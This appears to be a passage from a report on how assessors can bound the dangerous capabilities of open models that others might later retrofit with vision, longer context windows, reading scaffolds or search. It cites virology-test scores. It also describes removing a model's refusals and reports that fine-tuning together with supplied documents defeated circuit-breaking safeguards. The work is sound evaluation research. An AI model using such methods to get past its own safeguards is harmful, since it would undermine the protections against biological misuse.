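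Before training Kimi K2.5, Moonshot compared the two approaches using the same total amounts of text and image data. One model received 10 percent images throughout training. Another received only text for the first 80 percent of training, then an equal mix of text and images. The first model scored higher on all six measures, as this selection from *Kimi K2.5* shows.

| Measure | Images from the start | Images in the last fifth |
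|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge | 25.8 | 24.2 |
| Visual reasoning | 43.8 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.1 |

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, reached a more complicated result with models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better), both for ordinary text and for image captions. They fitted the formula

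$$L = L_0 + A\,D^{-\alpha} + C\,N^{-\eta} \pm B\,N^{-\gamma}\rho(R)\,\Phi.$$

$D$ is the effective amount of training data and $N$ the size of the model, so the first three terms describe the usual improvement with more data and larger models. The last term describes the effect of switching to images. $R$ is the share of image data after the switch, $\rho(R)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $R$ grows, and $\Phi$ rises from 0 towards 1 as training continues. The sign is minus for captions and plus for ordinary text.

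If the total data are fixed, a later switch leaves less time for the images, so their share $R$ has to be higher. Caption loss then falls and text loss rises, so on this measure late fusion does better than early fusion on vision and worse on text. But $\gamma$ is about 0.5 for captions and practically zero for text, so a model 100 times larger would keep only a tenth of late fusion's advantage on captions but its full disadvantage on text.

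Liew and colleagues tested this directly at two model sizes. Late fusion's advantage in caption loss shrank from 0.159 at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at one billion, close to what the formula predicts. This advantage did not consistently lead to better answers. On GQA, a test of questions about photographs, the schedule with the latest fusion scored lower than the one with the earliest at the smaller size (38.7 against 41.0 percent) and slightly higher at the larger size (42.1 against 41.3). On MME, another visual test, the order was the opposite of GQA's at both sizes.

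The two studies disagree less than they seem to. When Liew and colleagues measured how many questions the models got right, as Moonshot did, late fusion showed no consistent advantage. The studies still differ on visual questions, where Moonshot found a clear benefit from early fusion and Liew and colleagues found none. Differences in model size or data could account for this. The schedule with the latest switch in Liew and colleagues' smaller study was also extreme, because it used no ordinary text after the switch, whereas Moonshot kept half.

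Mustafa Shukor and others published earlier scaling laws for native multimodal models in 2025. As Liew and colleagues point out, that work mainly compared models that have a pre-trained image encoder with models that take in images without one, and it mixed text and image data from the start. It is relevant to how to build a natively multimodal sibling but provides little evidence about whether a text model can catch up later.

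Moonshot's result gives stronger support for using a native sibling as a stand-in, since it suggests the sibling would beat a late retrofit even if both used the same data. The scaling law gives weaker support. It suggests that a late retrofit could be better at describing images, but that the advantage should be small in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which is a long extrapolation from 3.5 billion. In both studies, the late model also received as much image data as the early one, which few modifiers could afford. Timing made a difference of less than five points in Moonshot's experiment, much less than the 22.6-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. A native sibling's lead probably comes more from how much it trained on images than from when it did so.

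### Kimi K2 and K2.5 as a sibling pair

The closest to an ideal pair is Kimi K2, a text-only model, and Kimi K2.5. Moonshot trained K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then produced K2.5 by training a nearly finished version of K2 on 15 trillion mixed text and visual tokens. The two share an architecture and most of their early training. By the standard of the timing experiments, K2.5 is itself partly a case of late fusion, because Moonshot added vision to a text model, though with a developer's budget.

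K2.5 is also at least as good on text as Kimi K2 Thinking, the version of K2 trained to reason at length. *Kimi K2.5* compares the two models on seven written tests, and K2.5 scored higher on all of them. The gains ranged from 1.6 points on a mathematics competition to 7.6 points on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. K2.5 would be a nearly ideal stand-in for an assessor who wanted an upper bound for K2 with added vision, but it did not exist when Moonshot released K2.

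Part of this improvement may come from visual training. Moonshot tested the model on written questions before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on visual tasks, such as counting objects and reading charts. Its score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and from 84.3 to 86.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score on a test of understanding long documents rose by a similar amount. These gains are small (on GPQA-Diamond, about four questions out of 198), and Moonshot does not report how the same amount of further training on text would have changed the scores.

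If visual training does improve reasoning, the sibling benefits too, which helps it serve as an upper bound. But visual training also raises the performance that the sibling has to match. A modifier who trains only an adapter gains nothing on text, while one who also trains the language model on visual tasks might gain two points. An assessor who assumed that added vision leaves reasoning unchanged would miss this gain.

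Visual training can also reduce a model's text ability. In experiments by Liew and colleagues, the 300-million-parameter model trained only on images in its final phase had a text loss of 6.31, compared with 3.41 for the model trained on a mixture throughout. Its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 36.9 to 29.4 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. When text made up 22 percent of the final phase, the loss was only 3.53. A sibling model that had lost text ability in this way would be a poor stand-in, even if it handled images well.

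Could outsiders afford to do what Moonshot did? K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, 15 trillion tokens require

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is about two million chip-hours, or $4 million at two dollars an hour. That is about what OpenAI needed for gpt-oss-120b. The estimate covers only the main stage and leaves out data, staff and failed runs.

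A hobbyist can't afford to continue training a trillion-parameter model for 15 trillion tokens. The adversary that Wallace and colleagues assumed, with a seven-figure budget, might be able to pay for the chips but would lack the expertise, since continued training at that scale is much like training a model from scratch. A rival AI company could do it. So for most stated budgets, a sibling model like K2.5 has had more visual training than any retrofit could provide.

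The adapters are at the other extreme. For the Qwen3 models, the first stage of training used at most 1.3 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Moonshot's 15 trillion. Many retrofits are possible in between, such as unfreezing part of the language model and training it on a hundred billion tokens of images and text. Neither the adapter study nor Moonshot's report shows how close such a retrofit would come to a native model.

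### Whether vision matters for dangerous tasks

Added vision would matter little if dangerous work could be done equally well from text. The best-known relevant test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the original version as 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, which the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with 57 virologists. Test-takers are given practical problems from a virology laboratory and must work out what went wrong or what to do next.

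In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) regard the VCT as more informative than the other common biology tests. Its questions rely on tacit, practical knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks, and were designed to be impossible to look up. In the recommended format, the model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, so guessing rarely works. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while the best model in June 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 percent. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence of low risk but caution that a high score is ambiguous.

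Developers of open models often leave out the image questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the company excluded multimodal tasks from its assessment of Code World Model, an open model for programming, and used 101 text-only questions from the VCT. The model scored 23.8 percent, close to the human experts' 22 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7 percent on the same questions.

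In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection did the same for its open model Beam. The current version of the VCT has 279 questions, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the 107 that need no image. Beam scored 52 percent on these, and experts scored 21.1 percent. The result excludes the other 172 questions, more than 60 percent of the test, and the report warns against reading Beam's score as performance on the complete test.

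Leaving out the questions with images can make a large difference. Without them, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent, the highest of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison. If it failed every question with an image, it would score 21.6 percent on the full test, roughly the level of the experts. If someone added vision that let it do as well on those questions as on the others, it would score 56.4 percent. A model with added vision would probably score somewhere between the two, but none of these reports gives one model's score both with and without the images.

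Reflection could have measured a stand-in fairly easily, because its comparison included Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, which can both process images. Reflection tested them only on the text questions. Their scores on the other 172 questions would have given a first estimate of what a strong open model can do with vision.

Even so, K2.6 might have been a poor stand-in for GLM-5.2. It scored 50.5 percent on the text questions, 5.9 points less than GLM-5.2. That is about six questions out of 107, which could be chance. If the difference is real, and answering an image question correctly requires both reading the image correctly and knowing the virology, as in the previous section's invented example, then K2.6 would have to read the images correctly about 12 percent more often than the retrofit ($56.4 / 50.5 \approx 1.12$) to match it. Given the results on BLINK, it probably could if the retrofit used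 the general-purpose adapter, but it might not if the adapter had been trained on laboratory photographs.

Whether vision helps people do the laboratory work is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from three companies. Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference well within chance.

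Sixty percent of the participants with AI uploaded images, so novices do use vision when they have it. But the number of images a participant uploaded did not predict success at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. This is only weak evidence that vision does not help, because participants whose cells were dying may have uploaded more photographs, which would hide any benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues did not compare models with vision to models without it.

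The case that vision matters for biological risk rests mainly on the design of the VCT, which was built on the view that many realistic laboratory problems need a picture. Vision may matter less for hacking, since Meta's hacking tests gave the models only a command line and a Python interpreter, both of which work in text.

### Choosing a sibling

An assessor should compare the two models' text ability in the dangerous field itself. K2.5's results in mathematics and general science are encouraging, but a general vision test would not have shown GLM-5.2's lead over K2.6 in virology. The comparison takes little work, because both models can answer the text-only questions. If the multimodal model scores lower, the assessor needs either evidence that its better vision makes up the difference or a different stand-in, such as the released model given a perfect written description of each image.

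The assessor should compare vision on the kinds of image that the task involves. For virology, these might be photographs of cell cultures and gels, often several at a time. The assessor can train an inexpensive adapter for the released model and compare the result with the sibling. If the adapted model does better on any important kind of image, the sibling is not an upper bound for that kind. Modifiers can train on a thousand examples of a narrow task, so the assessor should give the sibling the same examples, and remove its refusals if it declines to answer.

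Testing the multimodal sibling without the images is also useful. If its score barely falls, the questions did not require vision, and the result provides almost no evidence about a retrofit that adds vision.

The sibling should also have had more visual training than the stated budget could buy. K2.5 easily meets this requirement for a hobbyist's budget and probably for a criminal group's budget of a few million dollars, but not for a large AI company's. When no single model meets every requirement, the assessor can test several native models and take the highest score, which is an upper bound if at least one of them is a valid stand-in. Open models with vision are now common, so the extra cost is mostly from rerunning the test.

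## Long-context models as stand-ins for an extended context window

A longer context window is easier to add than vision, because the model already processes text and needs no new component. The natural stand-in for a model with an extended window is a sibling that the same developer trained on long documents. Such siblings have a much smaller lead over models with retrofitted context windows than natively multimodal models have over models with retrofitted vision. On some tasks, a model that reads a text in small pieces can beat one that reads it all at once.

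### How a model encodes position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate words to each other through attention. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each earlier token another list called a key. It multiplies the matching entries of the query and key and adds the results. This sum, the dot product, determines how much the earlier token influences the later one. The dot product by itself does not depend on word order, so the model needs another signal for each token's position.

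Most open models provide this signal by rotation. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as a point on a plane, and turn the point around the origin by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position $m$, pair number $j$ turns by

$$m\,\theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = b^{-2j/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query and $b$ is a constant, often 10,000. Low-numbered pairs turn quickly and high-numbered pairs slowly. If $R_m$ stands for all the rotations at position $m$, then for a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$,

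$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\,k.$$

The result depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so what the model learns about a word five tokens back applies anywhere in the text.

Llama 2 7B, whose original window is 4,096 tokens, shows why rotary position encoding breaks down in longer texts. Its queries have 128 entries, or 64 pairs. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, so training covers every angle many times. The last pair turns by only 0.000115 radians per token. It turns by 27 degrees over a 4,096-token text, and the model never sees a larger angle during training. Over an 8,192-token text, it turns by 54 degrees. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) explains that attention scores behave erratically at such unfamiliar angles, and that the model also spreads its attention more thinly over irrelevant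 tokens as the number of tokens grows.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) proposed a simple remedy for the first problem. The modifier divides every position by the scaling factor

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{new window}}{\text{old window}}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 2 doubles the window. Position 8,000 becomes 4,000, so the last pair turns by 26 degrees, which is within the range covered in training. But the first pair now turns by only half a radian per token, which places neighbouring tokens closer together than they ever were in training. Brief fine-tuning helps the model adjust.

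*YaRN* reduces this side effect by leaving the fastest pairs almost unchanged and slowing the slowest by the full factor. According to *PoSE* (2023), it uses a ramp to blend the two treatments for the pairs in between.

Other methods keep the rotation speeds and change the distances. Two of them, ReRoPE (2023) and Self-Extend, need no training. ReRoPE treats every token beyond a certain distance as if it were exactly that far away. Self-Extend keeps exact positions for nearby tokens and assigns one position to each block of distant tokens.

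### The advertised window and the usable one

The context window a developer advertises is the longest text the model is meant to accept, which can be much longer than the text it can use well. *RULER* (2024) introduced what is now the standard test of this difference. In eight of its 13 tasks, the model must find facts, known as needles, hidden in a long text. In one, it must follow a chain of variable assignments, in two it must find the most common words, and in two it must answer questions about documents. A program generates the texts, so testers can choose the length.

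The original study tested 17 models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models perfectly found a single "needle" hidden in the text, but almost all of them did worse on the other tasks as the texts got longer. Some copied passages from the text instead of answering, and others answered from what they had learned in training.

*Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 7B scored only 29.1 percent on RULER, a long-context benchmark, at its advertised window of 128,000 tokens. The paper's method, DPE, adjusts the model's positional embeddings and raised the score to 70.8 percent without any training. A long-context model used as a stand-in can therefore score far below its real ability if an assessor runs it exactly as the developer published it.

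### Llama 3 and its sibling

Meta trained Llama 3 8B for texts of about 8,000 tokens and later released Llama 3.1 8B, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues tested both at 128,000 tokens, along with several versions of the older model modified to handle longer texts.

| Model | RULER score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 0 |
| with YaRN, no training | 9.7 |
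| with ReRoPE, no training | 48.5 |
| with Self-Extend, no training | 48.5 |
| with DPE, no training | 56.1 |
| with further training by the company Gradient | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DPE | 81.9 |

To develop DPE, Lu and colleagues varied the longest distance that each group of pairs had to represent and checked whether the model could still find needles. The fastest and slowest pairs still worked at distances beyond those in training, but the middle ones failed immediately. DPE sets a separate maximum distance for each group and changes only the 48 pairs that contribute most to attention.

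An assessor who tried only YaRN would have concluded that Llama 3 was almost useless on long documents, and would have underestimated its score by 46 points. Better methods arrived later, but ReRoPE already existed when Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Llama 3 scored 48.5 with it. So the assessor could have avoided most of the error by trying several published methods and taking the best score.

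YaRN is a decent method, but here it was used without any training, and Lu and colleagues point out that methods that change the rotation speeds generally need some to work at their best. It also had to stretch the window sixteenfold. When they stretched the window of another small model, Mistral 7B, only fourfold, YaRN scored 62.4 and DPE 67.1. Tang and colleagues also found that YaRN fell further behind as the window grew, using an untuned version of Llama 3 8B. At 64,000 tokens, eight times the model's window, YaRN scored 31.9 and the best method 58.3. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 12.2 and 43.9. One trial retrofit is thus a much worse guide when the window has to grow a lot.

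The sibling, Llama 3.1, would have given a far better estimate. It beat every training-free retrofit of Llama 3 by at least 18 points, but its lead over Gradient's version on this test was only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The lead was this small even though, according to Lu and colleagues, Meta used 800 billion tokens to extend the Llama 3 family's window. Gradient used 1.4 billion, less than one five-hundredth as many. With vision, by contrast, native training on a huge amount of data gave the sibling a lead of more than 20 points over a cheap adapter.

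ProLong, another retrofit of Llama 3 8B, was trained on 41 billion tokens and did slightly better than the sibling, Llama 3.1. In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) averaged RULER scores over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and found 88.9 percent for ProLong and 88.3 percent for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 would therefore have failed as a strict upper bound, but by only 0.6 points. The assessor could have restored a margin by applying DPE to Llama 3.1 too, which raised its score at 128,000 tokens by eight points. Full elicitation of a long-context sibling includes using the best available method for handling positions.

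On other tests the sibling had a clearer lead. LV-Eval consists of questions about long documents, some of which require combining several facts. Llama 3.1 scored 26.6 at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, ProLong 25.6 and Gradient's model 14.1. The retrofits also did badly on ordinary short tasks. Across five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, Llama 3.1 averaged 61.5 percent, ProLong 40.8 and Gradient's model 37.4. Some of this gap exists because the retrofits were built on Llama 3, which was weaker than Llama 3.1. But ProLong solved only 10 percent of a set of simple programming problems, which suggests that extending the window had damaged it. The sibling would do better on a dangerous task that requires both a long document and good reasoning.

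### Windows of a million tokens and more

A sibling model's score is an upper bound only for texts that fit in the sibling's context window. Averaged over lengths up to one million tokens, Llama 3.1 scored 61.3 percent on RULER, while Gradient's long-context version of the older Llama 3 scored 77.8 percent. An assessor who used Llama 3.1's score as the upper bound at all these lengths would have underestimated the extended Llama 3 by more than 16 points.

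A context window of a million tokens or more is cheap to add. Xu and colleagues extended Llama 3.1 8B to one, two and four million tokens by combining YaRN with training on one billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on 100,000 short examples to preserve its general skills. The extension took between 5 and 13 hours on 256 H100 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about $2,600 for the one-million-token version and $6,700 for the four-million-token version, plus about $250 for the fine-tuning. That is too much for most hobbyists but very little for an organised group. Hobbyists can instead download the finished models, which Xu and colleagues published.

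All three models found a hidden number every time, at every length up to their limits. On RULER, the one-million-token model averaged 81.6 percent at lengths up to 512,000, compared with 79.6 for ProLong. It also kept its short-text ability, averaging 62.5 percent on the five ordinary tests.

Xu and colleagues present this as a win over ProLong, which used 41 times as much training data, but the comparison favors their models. ProLong started from Llama 3, which had a window of 8,000 tokens, while the new models started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already trained on long texts at great expense. The new models also scored slightly lower than both ProLong and the original Llama 3.1 at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The work does establish that once a developer has released a model with a moderately long window, others can lengthen it eightfold or more for a few thousand dollars.

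In July 2026, Tang and colleagues showed that a model's context window can be extended somewhat without training. Their method, Jet-Long, keeps exact positions for nearby tokens and groups distant ones, using the smallest groups that fit the text into the trained range. For a text four times as long as the window, it uses groups of four. If the text already fits, the method groups nothing and the model behaves exactly as before. They tested it on Qwen3-30B, which has a native window of 256,000 tokens.

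| Method | 256,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

The unmodified model still scored 67.2 percent at twice its official context window, so the official figure is a poor guide to how long a text the model can handle. With Jet-Long, the model lost less than three points at twice the window and about eleven at four times the window. YaRN did better than the unmodified model at a million tokens, but it lowered the model's score by 12 points on texts that already fit in the window.

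An assessor therefore has to state the text length along with the retrofit budget. If a model has a 256,000-token window, a sibling with the same limit can't stand in for a version that others extend to a million tokens.

### Leaving the text outside the window

All these retrofits put the whole text into the model. A modifier can instead leave the text in a file and let the model look up the parts it needs. If this works better than reading everything, then even a sibling model with a perfect long window does not give an upper bound on what the modified model can do.

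Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a scaffold of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The model gets only the text's length, a short sample from its beginning, and instructions for using the session.
2. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into slices.
3. The code can also send slices to a language model with a question, for example to classify each line, and store the answers in new variables.
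4. The software runs the code and shows the model a short extract of the output. The model then writes more code, and continues until it stores a final answer.

The maximum depth is how many levels of calls the scaffold allows. At depth 0 the model can only write code. At depth 1 it can call a language model on slices of the text. At depth 2 the models it calls can have their own Python sessions and make further calls.

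Zhang and colleagues compared the scaffold at depth 1 with the same models reading directly. They used OpenAI's GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls, and Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 directly | GPT-5 with scaffold | Qwen3-Coder directly | Qwen3-Coder with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
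| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 91.3 | 0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 23.1 |

The first two rows show that the scaffold can replace a longer window, but not that it outperforms one. The 1,000 documents and some of the code repositories were too long for either model's context window. A sibling model with a window of ten million tokens might have scored well on both tasks.

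The OOLONG tasks are a better test because their texts fit in the model's context window. In OOLONG, the model has to classify almost every entry in a long list and then answer a question about the totals, such as whether one category is more common than another. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to consider almost every pair of entries. GPT-5's context window could hold the 32,000-token list several times over, but the model still got practically nothing right by reading it directly. With the scaffold it scored 58.0, although a weaker model did the work on the slices. Code can go through every pair and count exactly, which is very hard to do in a single reading.

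Ordinary software can provide part of this benefit. OpenCode, a publicly available coding agent, scored zero on the document questions when Zhang and colleagues put the documents in GPT-5's prompt, and 94 percent when they put them in a file. On OOLONG-Pairs, however, it scored only 4.8 percent even with the file. A run of the scaffold on the document questions cost 99 cents on average, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read all the text once.

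### Where the scaffold fails

The scaffold can also make a model worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tried to reproduce the results with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Both found a single needle every time when they read the text directly. With the scaffold at depth 1, DeepSeek found it 85 percent of the time and Kimi 90 percent, and at depth 2 DeepSeek fell to 70 percent. In one task, DeepSeek had to find the "magic numbers" hidden in a text but answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which came from its training data.

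On OOLONG, with texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi scored 86.6 percent when reading directly, 60 at depth 1 and 55 at depth 2. DeepSeek scored 0 when reading directly because it wrote the answers it had found as long explanations, which the scoring program rejected. It scored 42.1 percent at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2, but its real gain over direct reading may have been small or even negative. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, so the difference between Kimi's 60 and 55 percent is a single question. Kimi's drop from direct reading is large enough to take more seriously.

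*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with about 650 OOLONG tasks and 500 from a broader test called LongBench-v2. Below 131,000 tokens, the recursive scaffold often did worse than direct reading. This conflicts with the original study, where GPT-5 did better with the scaffold at every length above about 16,000 tokens. The later study's more varied tasks may explain part of the disagreement, but the results also differ on OOLONG itself. In both studies, the scaffold helped once the text approached or exceeded the context window.

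Alizadeh and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from handling the text with code. On the code-repository questions, code alone raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 20 to 53.8 percent, and calls to a language model added only six more points. The scaffold helped most with code and structured data, and less with long conversations and documents, where the answer depends on understanding the whole text.

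Greater depth had mixed effects in the original study too. GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, but its score on the document questions rose from 44.7 to 68.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to errors in Qwen3-Coder's code, which spread when each called model also has to write code.

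Modifiers can probably fix many of these failures. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on 1,000 examples of the larger Qwen model using the scaffold. The smaller model's scores rose by a median of 28 percent on tasks unrelated to those examples. Three months after the original scaffold appeared, Alizadeh and colleagues raised Qwen3-Coder's score on the document questions from 37.1 to 59.7 percent without any training. They had the model write eight programs for each question, kept those that led to the most common answer, and chose among them by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. An assessor who saw the scaffold fail at release would have little reason to expect it to keep failing.

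The scaffold is slow, but that gives little protection against misuse. In Wang's tests, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a needle without the scaffold and 344.5 seconds with it at depth 2. That delay would ruin a commercial service, but it would hardly stop someone with weeks to plan an attack.

### Training a model to manage its own reading

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, October 2026) went further with fine-tuning. It gave Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, just two tools, one that reads a chosen range of tokens and one that starts a fresh copy of the model with a written task. Each copy could hold only 8,000 tokens. Without training, models used these tools badly. On a set of 100 questions, the copies that Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, made of itself cost over $300, and it still counted wrong.

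Sandlund therefore trained Qwen on artificial examples of good strategies, which he produced with help from Anthropic's leading models. For counting, the model repeatedly splits the text in half, gives each half to a copy of itself, and adds up the results. When order matters, each copy reads one section of the text and passes its notes to the next. The training texts were at most 14,000 tokens long.

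He compared the result with GPT-5.4, a much larger model that read the full text through a one-million-token window. On OOLONG at 320,000 tokens, the small model scored 47.0 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 47.9. GPT-5.4 was ahead by nine points at 160,000 tokens, and the small model was ahead by two at 80,000. With only 30 questions at each length, one can conclude only that the two were about equal on OOLONG. On RULER at 320,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 was clearly better, at 95.4 percent against 85.8.

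The small model found every needle in RULER at every length and lost points mostly on two other kinds of task. Between 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, its score for following chains of variables fell from 100 percent to 64, and its score for listing the most common words fell from 100 to 18. Sandlund attributes the drop in the word-listing score to a poor strategy, in which the copies pass on incomplete counts and so lose common words when the text is long. Better training examples might correct this.

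GPT-5.4 is from a different model family than Qwen. It is probably stronger on most tasks, and its context window is more than 100 times as large. Even so, it had no reliable lead over the trained Qwen on OOLONG when it read the text in one go. The comparison an assessor would most want is missing, because the service that ran the unmodified Qwen limited it to 64,000 tokens. On texts of 40,000 tokens, the longest it could be given there, the unmodified Qwen scored 38.8 percent on OOLONG by direct reading, and the trained version scored 53.5 percent.

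### Which tasks a long-context sibling bounds

A long-context sibling that reads the text directly is a reasonable upper bound when the text fits its window and the task is to find a few facts or to follow a long conversation or argument. Scaffolds have at best matched direct reading by strong models at finding facts. They have helped less on tasks that depend on understanding the whole text, although the evidence there is thinner. The sibling's margin over trained retrofits is small even on these tasks, so the assessor should also test the sibling with the best available position method and use the higher score.

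Direct reading is not an upper bound when the task involves nearly every line of a text or comparisons between many parts of it, or when the text exceeds the sibling's context window. Searching a large body of code for security flaws is probably such a task, since it involves many files and the model can use code to go through them. In these cases the assessor should also give the sibling the scaffold, try several depths, and fine-tune it on examples of good scaffold use if the stated budget would let a modifier do the same. The sibling can then read long passages directly or divide them up, so it has every reading method available to a modifier who gives the released model the same scaffold.

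## Perfect tools: supplying the right document, description or check

An oracle test gives the released model what a perfect tool would return. For each task, the assessor finds or writes that output by hand, puts it in the model's prompt and scores the answer.

The resulting score is an upper bound for any real tool that does the same job at the same point in the task. If the assessor supplies one document before the model starts work, the score limits what search tools can add by supplying documents at that point. The bound may not hold for a tool that the model can query twenty times or that returns a finished plan.

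### The right document

The clearest example is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model trained on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they first removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of about 6,000 typical of research on biological threats, which took out 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The models were otherwise the same, so any difference between them comes from the missing text.

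The filter worked well by ordinary measures. On one version of a public test of threat-related biology, the baseline scored 36.3 percent and the strictly filtered model scored 24.4 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. Their averages on four general tests were almost equal (56.1 and 55.5 percent). The missing knowledge was also hard to add back, as the filtered models still scored below the baseline after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers.

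O'Brien and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts of papers on the hazardous subjects. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer unaided and a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. Each model took the test closed-book, with the question alone, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and nearly as well as the baseline on the open-book one. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from the research group that led the work, likens the open-book version to a search tool with perfect retrieval.

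A closed-book score depends on the facts stored in a model's weights. A model with a search tool needs fewer of these facts, but it has to understand a passage and apply it to the question. It learns to do that from all its training text, most of which the filter kept, so closed-book scores understate what a filtered model can do once somebody connects it to search. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), models trained to suppress stored facts even used retrieved evidence better than ordinary models did.

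Even with the abstract, the filtered models scored slightly below the baseline. EleutherAI suggests that models perform best when they combine stored knowledge with the text in the prompt. If so, a modifier who adds search and also fine-tunes the model on biology papers could beat the released model's open-book score.

An assessor also has to remove any safeguards that stop the model from using the document. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. Models with this safeguard did badly even when given the abstract. But none of the safeguards they tested worked once they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

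*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) shows how far real search falls short of perfect search on research questions that need several documents. It has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people marked those that contain the evidence. Models either searched the collection or received all the marked documents.

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | All the right documents |
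|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Qwen3-32B, an open model, looks almost useless for research when it has to find documents with a real search engine, but it comes within about ten points of GPT-4.1 when given the right ones. Its main weakness is therefore searching. It made fewer than one search per question on average, while GPT-5 made more than 20 with the same search engine and scored 70.1 percent. Modifiers might train an open model to search more persistently, although Search-R1, a model of the same size that others had fine-tuned for search, also scored low, at 10.4 percent.

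### A correct description of an image

For a text-only model that may later gain vision, the perfect tool's output is a correct written description of the image. Even imperfect descriptions can work well. In *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a small vision model with 7 billion parameters discussed each image for up to five turns with a stronger model that could not see it. The stronger model was either DeepSeek-R1, which accepts only text, or GPT-4o with the images withheld. GPT-4o can also process images directly, so its results from reading about an image can be compared with its results from seeing it. MathVista and MathVision are sets of mathematics problems with pictures.

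| Test | GPT-4o, no image | GPT-4o, told about the image | GPT-4o, with the image | DeepSeek-R1, told about the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 48.9% | 64.6% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 29.4% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| MathVista | 30.9% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 72.7% |
| MathVision | 28.8% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 48.5% |

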